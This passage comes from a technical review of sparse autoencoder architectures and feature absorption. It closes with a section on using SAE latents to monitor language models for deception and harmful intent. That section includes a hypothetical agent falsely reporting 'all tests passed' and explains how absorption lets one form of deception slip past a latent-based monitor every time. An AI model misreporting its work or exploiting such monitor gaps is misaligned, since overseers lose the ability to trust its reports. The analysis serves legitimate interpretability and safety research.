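Matching pursuit is a more abrupt version of the same idea. It picks the latent with the highest score, subtracts that latent's contribution from the input, rescores all the latents on what is left, and picks again. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces the method to a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang. If r is the part of the input still unexplained and d is the chosen direction, the update is

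new r = r − (d · r) d

On the French question, the SAE picks the French latent first. Subtracting its contribution leaves only half of the question direction, so the Spanish latent's score drops from 0.6 to 0. The SAE then picks the question latent, and the reconstruction is exact.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around matching pursuit, with no separate encoder because the decoder directions also determine the scores. Costa and colleagues cite evidence that a parent's direction in a language model tends to be at right angles to its children's, while siblings' directions can overlap. Matching pursuit suits this arrangement because the remainder after each pick is at right angles to the direction just chosen, so the next pick tends to add something new. Later subtractions can bring back part of an earlier direction, but Costa and colleagues found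 this hardly happened in practice.

A test of hierarchy used 20 artificial concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. SAEs with ReLU or BatchTopK showed absorption, and their children's directions moved towards the parent's. An SAE with nested dictionaries kept parents and children apart but pushed siblings' directions away from each other. Only matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and the sibling relations, although it did worse when siblings overlapped strongly.

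A likely reason is that once the SAE has picked the parent's latent, the child's latent has only the child's own direction left to learn. The result is encouraging, but the tree was small, and the measures compared decoder directions instead of checking whether each parent's latent fired whenever the parent was present.

Costa and colleagues also trained SAEs on four image models. Matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. On joint activations for images and captions, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents that fired for only one of the two, while matching pursuit learned more latents that fired for both. Matching pursuit therefore seems to have reduced one kind of splitting.

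The latents that it picked together on an input overlapped less than those in other SAEs, but latents across its whole dictionary overlapped more. The higher overall overlap could mean that the dictionary represents related concepts faithfully, or that latents have mixed in parts of one another's features, which is how *Sparse but Wrong* interprets high average overlap.

### When a better fit gives worse latents

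Matching pursuit can't undo a bad pick. Suppose a text is about French cooking, and "French" and "cooking" are at right angles, each with strength 1. A "wine" latent overlaps with both by 0.6, although the text doesn't mention wine. It scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so matching pursuit picks it first. After two more picks, "wine" is still active at 1.2, "French" and "cooking" are at 0.28 each, and the squared error is 0.40. The locally competitive algorithm with λ = 0.2 ends with "French" and "cooking" at 0.71 and "wine" at 0.14. "Wine" is still wrongly active, but it is now much weaker than the two correct latents.

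Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of this problem on SynthSAEBench's artificial data. They put the same features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, which made the directions overlap more. Matching pursuit then explained more of the variance, while every other design explained less. However, matching pursuit's directions matched the true features less well, and its F1 fell. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction. When directions overlap more, a flexible search has more ways to build an input from the wrong ones.

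Matching pursuit had a similar weakness on a real model. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents on 300 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE stopped picking latents when the error fell below a threshold or when it kept picking the same latent, so the number of picks could vary. According to Vafaii and colleagues, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better than ordinary ones but were worse at detecting concepts from a few latents and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical interpretability work.

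Later results make matching pursuit look somewhat better. Vafaii and colleagues matched learned directions one-to-one with the true ones on SynthSAEBench data and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. With 4,096 latents, reducing the number of dimensions from 768 to 256 lowered matching pursuit's score from 0.71 to 0.68 and BatchTopK's from 0.73 to 0.49. Matching pursuit may exploit overlap between directions, but overlap lowered BatchTopK's score far more.

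Matching pursuit also had an advantage when the dictionary had as many latents as features (16,384). Its F1 was 0.78, compared with 0.45 for BatchTopK, which had about 1,700 dead latents. But much of that gap came from how the SAEs were trained. With better treatment of dead latents and other adjustments, BatchTopK reached 0.68 and JumpReLU 0.85.

### BeFOND and explaining away

Vafaii and colleagues' own model, BeFOND, is closer to the locally competitive algorithm. It has no trained encoder. Each latent holds a probability r that its feature is present, and the direction's length sets the feature's strength. If the noise in the data has variance 1, the evidence for latent i is

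evidenceᵢ = dᵢ · a − ‖dᵢ‖²/2 − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ) rⱼ

BeFOND adds a multiple of this evidence to the latent's log-odds, converts the result back to a probability, and repeats. The last term is the inhibition, which uses r instead of the activity f.

Vafaii and colleagues work through the earlier example of rain and a sprinkler numerically, giving each a prior probability of 10 percent. The lawn is equally wet in both cases below. The roof, which only rain can wet, is halfway between dry and wet in one case and fully wet in the other.

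| Probability of | Exact | BeFOND | Best encoder with one weighted sum per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, roof halfway | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Sprinkler, roof halfway | 29% | 23% | 14% |
| Rain, roof wet | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Sprinkler, roof wet | 3% | 2% | 6% |

The wet roof lowers the probability of the sprinkler from 29 to 3 percent. BeFOND isn't exact, since it treats the two causes as independent given the evidence, but it comes closer to the exact answer than the best one-shot encoder.

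The example also shows why Vafaii and colleagues' theorem about single weighted sums holds. While rain is uncertain, a little more water on the roof is strong evidence against the sprinkler, but once rain is almost certain, more water on the roof hardly changes the sprinkler's probability. A single weighted sum gives roof evidence the same weight relative to lawn evidence for every input, so it can't always give the exact probability.

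The theorem covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK. It doesn't cover TopK, but TopK can still fail to explain evidence away, as the French question showed.

To test whether inhibition matters for learning, Vafaii and colleagues trained versions of BeFOND with some or all interactions between latents removed. With 4,096 latents and 256 dimensions, the version without any interactions scored 0.28 for recovery of the true directions. Restoring only the inhibition raised the score to 0.69. Restoring only the excitation, which occurs between latents whose directions are partly opposed, left the score at 0.28 and activated almost every latent.

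This is strong evidence that BeFOND needs inhibition, even though each version was trained only once. It is weaker evidence that inhibition beats ranking, because the latents in the version without interactions had no way to compete on an input. The score of 0.69 is about the same as matching pursuit's.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Vafaii and colleagues then trained BeFOND and BatchTopK on the same 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They measured accuracy on SAEBench's concept-detection test using one or five latents. They also used RAVEL, which tests whether changing some latents can alter one of an entity's attributes, such as a city's country, without altering others, such as its language.

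| Test | Design | 16,000 latents | 65,000 | 131,000 | 524,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | BeFOND | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| One latent | BatchTopK | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Five latents | BeFOND | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.817 |
| Five latents | BatchTopK | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| RAVEL | BeFOND | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| RAVEL | BatchTopK | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.748 |

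The RAVEL improvement is large and appears at every size. At the largest size, BeFOND was better at both changing the intended attribute and preserving the others. The advantage in detecting concepts from one latent is small but grows with dictionary size. With five latents, the two designs are practically tied. The largest difference, 0.003, is within the noise that Chanin's audit found for a single run.

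BeFOND also outscored the 524,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE on RAVEL and one-latent detection, after training on 160 times fewer tokens. But BatchTopK matched that SAE's one-latent accuracy with the same number of training tokens as BeFOND, so inhibition can't explain most of the reduction in training data.

More rounds of inhibition didn't always help. Accuracy at detecting concepts peaked within the first few rounds, whereas RAVEL scores generally kept improving for longer. Repeated inhibition may therefore be more useful for separating concepts well enough to change one at a time than for detecting them. It also slows training, since BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

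### Is the dictionary the bottleneck?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replacing an SAE's one-shot encoder with a repeated procedure would help recover the true features. It kept the dictionaries that SAEs had learned and found the activities with FISTA, a repeated method that minimises the same L1 loss as the locally competitive algorithm. Vafaii and colleagues report that this failed to close the gap in recovering the true features. The learned directions limited recovery more than the encoder did.

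Vafaii and colleagues also describe similar results from real models, reported in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026). Refining the activities of BatchTopK SAEs with repeated steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed how well their latents detected concepts. Replacing the encoder entirely made feature splitting worse in TopK SAEs for Gemma. The smaller model Pythia-160M showed some gains, including in tests that intervened on latents, so better inference can help even when the dictionary is fixed.

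Inhibition still matters, because the latents that fire during training determine which directions get updated. In BeFOND's ablation, removing inhibition damaged the dictionary itself. But inhibition during training isn't enough on its own. Another model in Vafaii and colleagues' comparison also used repeated inference, but with an ordinary learning rule. On Gemma, it did worse than BatchTopK at every dictionary size, both on RAVEL and at detecting concepts from a single latent.

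BeFOND's learning rule corrects for how often latents are active, so rare features don't get much smaller updates than common ones. On artificial data with 16,384 latents, Vafaii and colleagues replaced this rule with ordinary gradient steps and retuned the training. Recovery of the true directions was still below 0.50 after 100,000 updates, while the complete model had reached 0.50 after 1,000. BeFOND's advantage over other SAEs therefore can't be credited to inhibition alone.

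### Duplicates and parents

Inhibition based on overlap handles parent and child latents well if the dictionary is clean. The directions u for "starts with S" and v for the word "short" are at right angles, so their latents don't inhibit each other and both can fire on "short". If two sibling latents overlap, the one that fits better inhibits the other, as desired.

The following derivation applies inhibition to the absorbed latents from the earlier k = 1 example, where the parent is u and the child is (u + v)/1.41. Their cosine similarity is 0.71, and the threshold is small enough to ignore.

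| Input | Parent latent's score | Child latent's score | Inhibition from the better match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, another S word | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 × 1 = 0.71, on the child's latent | only the parent's latent fires |
| u + v, "short" | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, on the parent's latent | only the child's latent fires |

Both reconstructions are exact. On "short", the inhibition exactly cancels the parent latent's score. The French latent suppressed the Spanish one in the same way in the earlier example, but that text wasn't Spanish, while "short" does start with S. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it uses only overlaps and activities, and in both cases an active latent has already supplied the relevant direction.

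Repeated inhibition makes an absorbed dictionary easier to use because it keeps the general and specific latents from firing together. TopK needs a negative encoder weight to do this when k is large enough to select both, but repeated inhibition does not.

The training loss can also still favour absorption. The locally competitive algorithm's L1 penalty encourages it, as in a ReLU SAE. Absorption also helps matching pursuit when it can select only a few latents, as it helps TopK when k is small. BeFOND's loss penalises activating an improbable latent, so using one latent for "short" can give a lower loss than using two, at least if the prior probabilities stay fixed.

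Vafaii and colleagues report no absorption scores for BeFOND in the main text or appendices, so whether it absorbs in practice is unknown. The closest evidence is an F1 of 0.97, averaged over all features, on artificial data with 16,384 latents. That average leaves little room for widespread gaps, but parents make up only about 16 percent of the features, so they could average as low as 0.82 if every other feature had a perfect F1. The dictionary also had one latent for every true feature, so the test didn't show what happens when there are too few latents to represent every concept.

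## Can competition be arranged so that general and specific concepts coexist?

None of the selection rules described so far treats general latents differently from specific ones. A latent for "starts with S" competes with one for "short" just as it competes with any other latent. Some newer designs train the general latents on a task that the specific ones can't help with, while others give the two kinds separate places or penalise overlap between their directions. These designs reduce absorption considerably, but each has its own drawback.

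### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their main SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents. The smallest dictionary consists of the first 2,048 latents, and the next ones of the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The largest contains all of them. Each training step works as follows:

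1. The encoder scores all the latents, and BatchTopK selects the active ones as usual.
2. The decoder reconstructs the input using only the active latents among the first 2,048.
3. The decoder adds the active latents from the next group to get a second reconstruction, and continues until it has five.
4. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors, plus the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents.

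Selection works as in any BatchTopK SAE, but competition in the loss changes because later latents can't contribute to the smaller reconstructions.

An example shows the effect on absorption. Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the last. As before, u and v are their features' directions. If the "starts with S" latent fires on "short", the first four reconstructions lack only v, so each has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire because the "short" latent also supplies u, those four reconstructions lack both directions, and each has an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the loss. Even when it frees a place for an unrelated feature, the loss is 3 higher than with the best choice of clean latents.

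This protection disappears when both latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other. The last group has 34,816 latents, more than half of the dictionary, so many pairs could be unprotected. Choosing the group boundaries at random for each batch would sometimes separate such a pair. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues did this in a toy model, but fixed boundaries gave slightly better scores on Gemma.

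In the toy model, which had a tree of 20 features, the parents' latents kept firing when their children were present. For a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general latent stopped firing on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fired on "Lily".

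On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. However, it explained 70 percent of the variance, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK, and took about 50 percent longer to train. It also did much better on two tests that remove concepts by ablation, but those are the two that failed Chanin's audit, so these results add little evidence.

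Tests with known features give conflicting results on nested dictionaries. They had the best latents in the comparison by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that they had the worst on the same benchmark. Its score was the average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one. With k = 100, this was 0.825 for TopK, 0.489 for BatchTopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, the nested dictionary. Nesting can't explain most of Matryoshka's gap to TopK, since plain BatchTopK was also far behind. With k = 20, BatchTopK and Matryoshka were nearly level, at 0.322 and 0.309. Differences in training may explain the conflict, which remains unresolved.

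### What the inner dictionaries mix in

The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input by itself, which makes it prone to hedging. In the Gemma experiment it had 2,048 latents, within the range of sizes where hedging was worst in ordinary SAEs.

Hedging and absorption push a parent's encoder weights on its children in opposite directions, so *Feature Hedging* proposes multiplying the inner loss by a number β chosen to make the two effects cancel. The paper tests this on a toy model with one parent, present in 25 percent of inputs, and three children, each present in 15 percent of the inputs that contain the parent. The inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent.

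| Weight on the inner loss | Parent latent's encoder weights on the children |
|---|---|
| β = 0, an ordinary SAE | negative (absorption) |
| β = 0.25 | almost zero |
| Inner loss alone trains the parent's latent | positive (hedging) |

One value of β can't suit every child if some are more common than others. When the three children occurred in 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's inputs, the best β was about 0.17, which still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

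The same idea helped on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries. Weighting each dictionary at 0.75 times the next larger one reduced splitting and made concepts easier to detect from a few latents, compared with both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE. Absorption stayed low. This result is more reliable than most SAE comparisons because it uses ten training runs per setting.

### Children that need their parents

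Matryoshka training encourages an order from general to specific, but it doesn't specify which latents belong together. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in two or four layers and assigns each latent above the first layer to a parent in a lower one. A latent can also attach directly to the root of the tree, and then has no real parent.

A child unit can fire only if its parent does. Each layer also has its own limit on active units. A two-layer SAE with an L0 of 32 allows 26 in the first layer and 6 in the second, so a child in the second layer can't displace a parent in the first.

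This gate alone would still allow partial absorption, because any activity above zero opens it. The parent's latent could fire weakly while the child's latent supplied the rest of the parent's direction. The Tree SAE therefore also has a reconstruction loss at every level, as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the loss rises when the parent's latent fires too weakly.

A fixed tree would leave some children assigned to parents that rarely fire, and those children could hardly learn. Every few thousand training steps, the method adds up the loss on the inputs where each possible parent fires. A high total means that the parent fires often or leaves large errors, so more children could help. The method hands out children one at a time, each to the parent with the highest total divided by the number of children it would then have. If three parents have totals of 12, 6 and 3 and there are four children,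 the first gets three and the second gets one. The method moves only children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens. In one four-layer SAE, 8 percent of the third layer's latents were dead without reassignment and almost none with it.

Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 Small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than TopK SAEs. They reconstructed activations better than both, although their latents' directions overlapped slightly more than those of Matryoshka SAEs. With a quarter as many latents, the Tree SAE had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAE, and with twice as many, the two were about equal. Matching pursuit reconstructed activations best but had more absorption and splitting than TopK, so its success on small artificial trees doesn't seem to carry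 over to language models.

Dead latents are still a weakness. The SAEs in the main comparison used the auxiliary loss only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. Cao and colleagues suggest that a softer gate might work better than further improving the reassignment method.

### Why firing together is not enough

Researchers usually identify parents and children in other SAEs by activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires. Cao and colleagues show that this measure can pair unrelated latents. One latent fired on about 20 percent of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet it had perfect coverage of many specific latents. Another fired mainly on time expressions such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", which made a latent for political words look like its child.

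They add a second condition. A probe learns to detect the inputs on which the child's latent fires, which gives a direction d* for the child's whole concept. The score is the smaller of two dot products:

min(d* · child's direction, d* · parent's direction)

If d* points along u + v, a clean pair with directions u and v scores 0.71, because each latent supplies part of the concept. If the parent's direction is unrelated, the score is near zero. For the politics latent, the probe's direction had little in common with the time latent's direction.

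Absorption causes the opposite error. If a parent's latent never fires when the child's latent does, coverage is zero even though the concepts are related. An absorbed pair would still score 0.71 on the second condition, because the child's direction now fully matches d* and the parent's still partly matches it. The two conditions therefore detect different problems, and a sound pair should meet both.

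Cao and colleagues applied both conditions to 100 parents per SAE and found substantially more valid pairs in Tree SAEs than in any other design. This is partly due to how Tree SAEs are built, since the gate guarantees coverage and the loss at every level encourages the second condition. Some pairs in the tree still failed, and the time and politics latents came from a Tree SAE.

### Competition among siblings

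*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) gives every general latent a small SAE of its own. The general latents compete under TopK with k = 32. Each winner activates its SAE, which has 16 or 64 specific latents in a space of four or eight dimensions, and only the highest-scoring one fires. A latent for "apple" would compete with "banana" and "pear" but never with "fruit" or with specific latents under other general latents. The loss also includes the error from reconstructing the input using the general latents alone, with a weight of 0.1, much like a two-level Matryoshka SAE.

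The groups often make sense. For example, a general latent for marriage was grouped with specific latents for weddings, engagements and divorce, and a general latent for the San Francisco Bay Area was grouped with a specific latent for Stanford.

On Gemma 2 2B, this hierarchical SAE had less absorption than TopK, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened. It also relied less on separate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into three languages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. For English and French, the two sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for TopK. Across the six language pairs, the differences were 14 to 20 percent smaller than with TopK.

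The hierarchical SAE matched the reconstruction of a TopK SAE that needed four times as much computation. But it can have 64 active latents, 32 general and 32 specific, while the TopK SAE has 32. The comparison shows that the design is efficient to run, and is weaker evidence of how well it performs at equal sparsity.

Letting only one child of each parent win works for dog breeds, since a dog usually has only one breed, but it works less well for topics, because a sentence can mention both an engagement and a divorce. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a version in which several children of an active parent can win.

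### Keeping directions apart

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) keeps BatchTopK selection and penalises latents with similar decoder directions, rather than building in a hierarchy. The penalty is the square of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent, averaged over latents.

Suppose a parent latent has direction u and each of its three absorbed children has a direction along u + v, with a different v for each child. Every latent's highest cosine similarity to another latent is then 0.71, and the penalty is 0.5. If each child's direction is along its v alone, the penalty is zero. The penalty discourages absorption because when the children's directions don't contain u, the parent latent has to fire to supply it.

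Comparing every pair among 65,536 latents would be slow, so each training step divides them at random into eight blocks and compares only latents in the same block. A given pair is therefore compared in about one step out of eight.

Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs on layer 20 of two language models, at an L0 of 70:

| Design | Gemma 2 2B: absorption | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: variance explained |
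|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

OrtSAE removed a little over half of BatchTopK's absorption in both models and lost less than one percentage point of variance explained. At layer 12 of Gemma, it removed 65 percent. Matryoshka removed 85 to 93 percent at layer 20 but lost three to five percentage points of variance explained.

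A penalty on overlap also pushes apart directions that really overlap, such as those for French and Spanish in the earlier example. *C²R* (2026) describes an alternative that depends on the activation strength of similar latents, partly to protect rare features from a uniform penalty. Adding it to OrtSAE improved the results further.

### One parent with three children

The next table compares the designs on the features fruit, apple, banana and pear, assuming that each design works as intended. All the features have strength 1, and the distinctive parts of the children are at right angles to each other and to fruit. Each entry lists the latents that fire, and the number of latents listed is the number of places used.

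| Design | Input: fruit only | Input: fruit and apple | Input: fruit, apple and pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK with full absorption | fruit | apple | apple, pear |
| Matryoshka, Tree SAE or OrtSAE | fruit | fruit, apple | fruit, apple, pear |
| Hierarchical SAE | fruit, and one child weakly | fruit, apple | fruit, and either apple or pear |

Absorption needs one fewer active latent whenever a child concept is present, but the fruit latent then does not activate on any apple. On the third input, the apple and pear latents both add the fruit direction, so the reconstruction includes it twice and has a squared error of 1.

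The three designs in the second row need the extra place, which at a fixed L0 has to come from another feature. This may be one reason Matryoshka and OrtSAE explain less variance than BatchTopK. The three designs also fail in different ways. A Matryoshka SAE's fruit latent may contain a little of each child. In a Tree SAE, if the fruit latent isn't selected on the third input, the apple and pear latents can't fire either, and the error is 3 instead of 1. OrtSAE loses nothing in this example, but it would distort the apple and pear directions if the two fruits had something in common besides being fruit.

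The hierarchical SAE uses one general latent and one specific latent for every input. On the third input it leaves out a child, which gives an error of 1, unless one of its specific latents represents apples and pears together.

### Does the network have a hierarchy to find?

An SAE that forces its latents into a tree will produce a tree whether or not the network's own concepts form one. The clearest evidence that they do is geometric. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared parent and child concepts from WordNet, a database that records which nouns are kinds of which others. The directions for pairs such as "mammal" and "dog" had an average cosine similarity of about 0.72, and the difference between the two directions was perpendicular to the parent's at every layer. This is almost exactly how u relates to u + v when u and v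 are perpendicular and equally long, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71.

Some evidence also suggests that models use this structure. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), information about hierarchies occupies a small subspace that differs between domains such as places and people, and interventions on it affect predictions most within the same domain. This fits the hierarchical SAE, which gives each general latent its own small subspace. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of hierarchy in ordinary SAEs for Pythia-160M, where the relation between parents' and children's directions was stronger for real WordNet families than for 500 sets with randomised siblings.

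But Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation. Words that are closer in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. Nava and Wyart proved that, under mild conditions, this alone makes the main directions of simple word embeddings separate broad categories first and finer ones later. In one example, the embeddings separated plants from animals, then birds from fish. The vectors that an earlier Google model, Gemma 2B, uses to score possible next words had the same pattern. The geometry is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

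The origin of the geometry matters less for absorption than for interpreting a Tree SAE's branches as steps in the model's reasoning. A general latent needs only a direction for the general concept, wherever that direction came from. OrtSAE, which doesn't assume a hierarchy, also reduces absorption, so at least part of the improvement doesn't depend on imposing one.

The assumption that each concept has a single parent is harder to defend. "Short" starts with S, is an adjective and is the opposite of "long", but a Tree SAE can make it the child of only one of these. Strict nesting is also doubtful. The "st" latent that absorbed many S words also fired on fragments such as "estanding". As a child of "starts with S" in a Tree SAE or a hierarchical SAE, it could not do this unless its parent wrongly fired too. Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE don't require a parent to fire with its child, so they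 are safer when concepts overlap without being nested.

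## What does this mean for finding safety-relevant concepts?

Safety researchers want to tell from a model's activations whether it is deceiving someone, whether a user means harm, or whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Absorption could hide such concepts, because each is general and has many specific forms. In most published comparisons, linear probes have detected concepts like these better than SAEs, but none of the results below shows that absorption was the reason.

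### Why these concepts are at risk

Deception can take the form of a phishing email, a fake identity or a false claim to have run tests. If an SAE has a general latent for deception and narrower ones for these forms, a narrower latent can absorb the general direction, as the "short" latent did with "starts with S".

Deception is also rare in most text. Under ordinary training, a rare feature gets small updates, so it may never get a latent of its own. BeFOND's learning rule corrects for these small updates. Rarity could also limit absorption, because each form of deception is rarer than deception as a whole, and a form without a latent can't absorb anything. Common forms, such as phishing, are therefore the most likely to cause gaps.

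Under TopK, a deception latent could also fail to fire because latents for topic and syntax score higher. Suppose an AI agent writes "all tests passed" without having run any tests, and an SAE with k = 4 gives these scores: software testing 3.1, past tense 2.4, programming 1.9, short sentences 1.6 and deception 1.1. The deception latent doesn't fire, although it would with a fixed threshold of 1. These numbers are invented, and a real deception latent might rank higher. But the words "all tests passed" are the same whether or not they are true, so the latents for the sentence's topic could plausibly score highest.

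### A monitor with gaps

Suppose a monitor checks a million inputs, 1,000 of them deceptive, and raises an alarm whenever a deception latent fires. Other latents have absorbed 30 percent of the deceptive cases, so the monitor catches 700 and misses 300. It also raises 1,000 false alarms, which means 41 percent of its alarms are correct.

When absorption causes a monitor to miss 30 percent of deception cases, whether a case escapes depends on what kind of deception it is. If a latent for fake test results has absorbed that form of deception, an agent that lies only about test results will escape every time. If each case instead had an independent 30 percent chance of escaping, the monitor should eventually catch an agent that deceives repeatedly, since ten cases in a row would escape only about 6 times in a million.

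Lowering the threshold might not help, because absorption can push the deception latent's score on these cases to zero. Adding the absorbing latents to the monitor works better, but it can also add false alarms:

| Latents that raise an alarm | Cases caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception only | 700 | 1,000 | 41% |
| Also fake test results | 850 | 1,050 | 45% |
| Also false identities | 940 | 1,260 | 43% |
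| Also invoices | 980 | 5,220 | 16% |

Adding the first two latents recovers 240 of the 300 missed cases with few false positives, because those latents fire mostly on deception. The third recovers 40 more, but it fires on invoices in general, most of which are honest. Real absorbing latents can be this broad, as Zhang and colleagues found with first letters. The last 20 cases are scattered among latents that each absorb only one or two, so they would be hard to recover.

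To know which latents to add, someone needs labelled examples of deception that the main latent misses. With enough labelled examples, they could train a linear probe instead. Adding latents to the monitor therefore makes most sense for someone who wants to understand the misses, or who has too few examples to train a good probe.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed test on a safety-relevant concept. They wanted to detect harmful user requests, even disguised ones. They expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data, and so cope better with new kinds of prompts.

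The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous instruction. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. A harder test set had 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

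A linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the harder test. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on the harder test, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

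Smith and colleagues list absorption among the known flaws of SAEs, but didn't test whether it caused this result. Another of their experiments, in which they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, suggests it can't be the whole explanation. Absorption alone shouldn't affect such a probe much, because it leaves the general direction in the reconstruction. Yet performance on the harder test fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with those that had more training on chat data, so some of the relevant information was missing from the reconstruction altogether. If these drops are in AUROC, the probe went from ranking fewer than one pair in 1,000 wrongly to about one in 20.

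Single latents may have failed because the model does not represent harmful intent as one feature, because the SAE has no latent for it, or because absorption or splitting divided it among several latents. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes. They also note that an SAE can have good latents for misleading patterns, and limiting a probe to a few latents does not necessarily prevent it from using them.

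In an online exchange with Smith's co-author Neel Nanda, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He therefore saw the result as stronger evidence about a particular use of interpretability than about SAEs. Nanda replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks's point is a good reason not to use the harder test to measure how complete the dictionary is, but the information missing from the reconstructions is still a flaw of the SAEs.

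### Other detection tests

The result extends beyond harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a tweet is happy. It also varied the number of examples, the balance between the classes and the number of wrong labels. According to Peng and colleagues, SAE probes did not outperform ordinary probes overall in any of these settings.

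SAE probes did win on some datasets, so they might still have been useful in combination with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this, but combinations with SAE probes didn't consistently beat those without them. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish absorption from a missing latent or a poor reconstruction, so these results also don't show why adding SAE probes didn't reliably help.

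Smith and colleagues mention two studies of other safety-relevant concepts. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in a test on biology-related misuse when the classifier used each latent's highest activity in the prompt. Smith and colleagues attribute that advantage to how the method collects evidence from different parts of the text, and think a better baseline might remove it. They don't attribute either result to absorption.

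Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that most of these evaluations used clean labels and test data that resembled the training data, so they may underestimate SAEs. This criticism is reasonable for many of the 113 tasks, but Smith and colleagues also tested on unfamiliar data, where SAE probes had the most trouble. Goodfire has itself since used probes to detect a known problem, models exploiting flaws in how their tasks are scored (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026).

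### Strong cues and spread-out behaviour

A latent can also seem to represent a behaviour when it only detects words that often accompany it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied this problem for reasoning and explain it with a simple model of an activation vector:

h = a × cue + b × rest

The cue is a single direction, perhaps for the word "wait", which often appears when a model reconsiders an answer. The rest is a random vector spread evenly over n other directions, which represent the ways to express the same reasoning. All the directions are at right angles to each other, and the dictionary has one latent for each.

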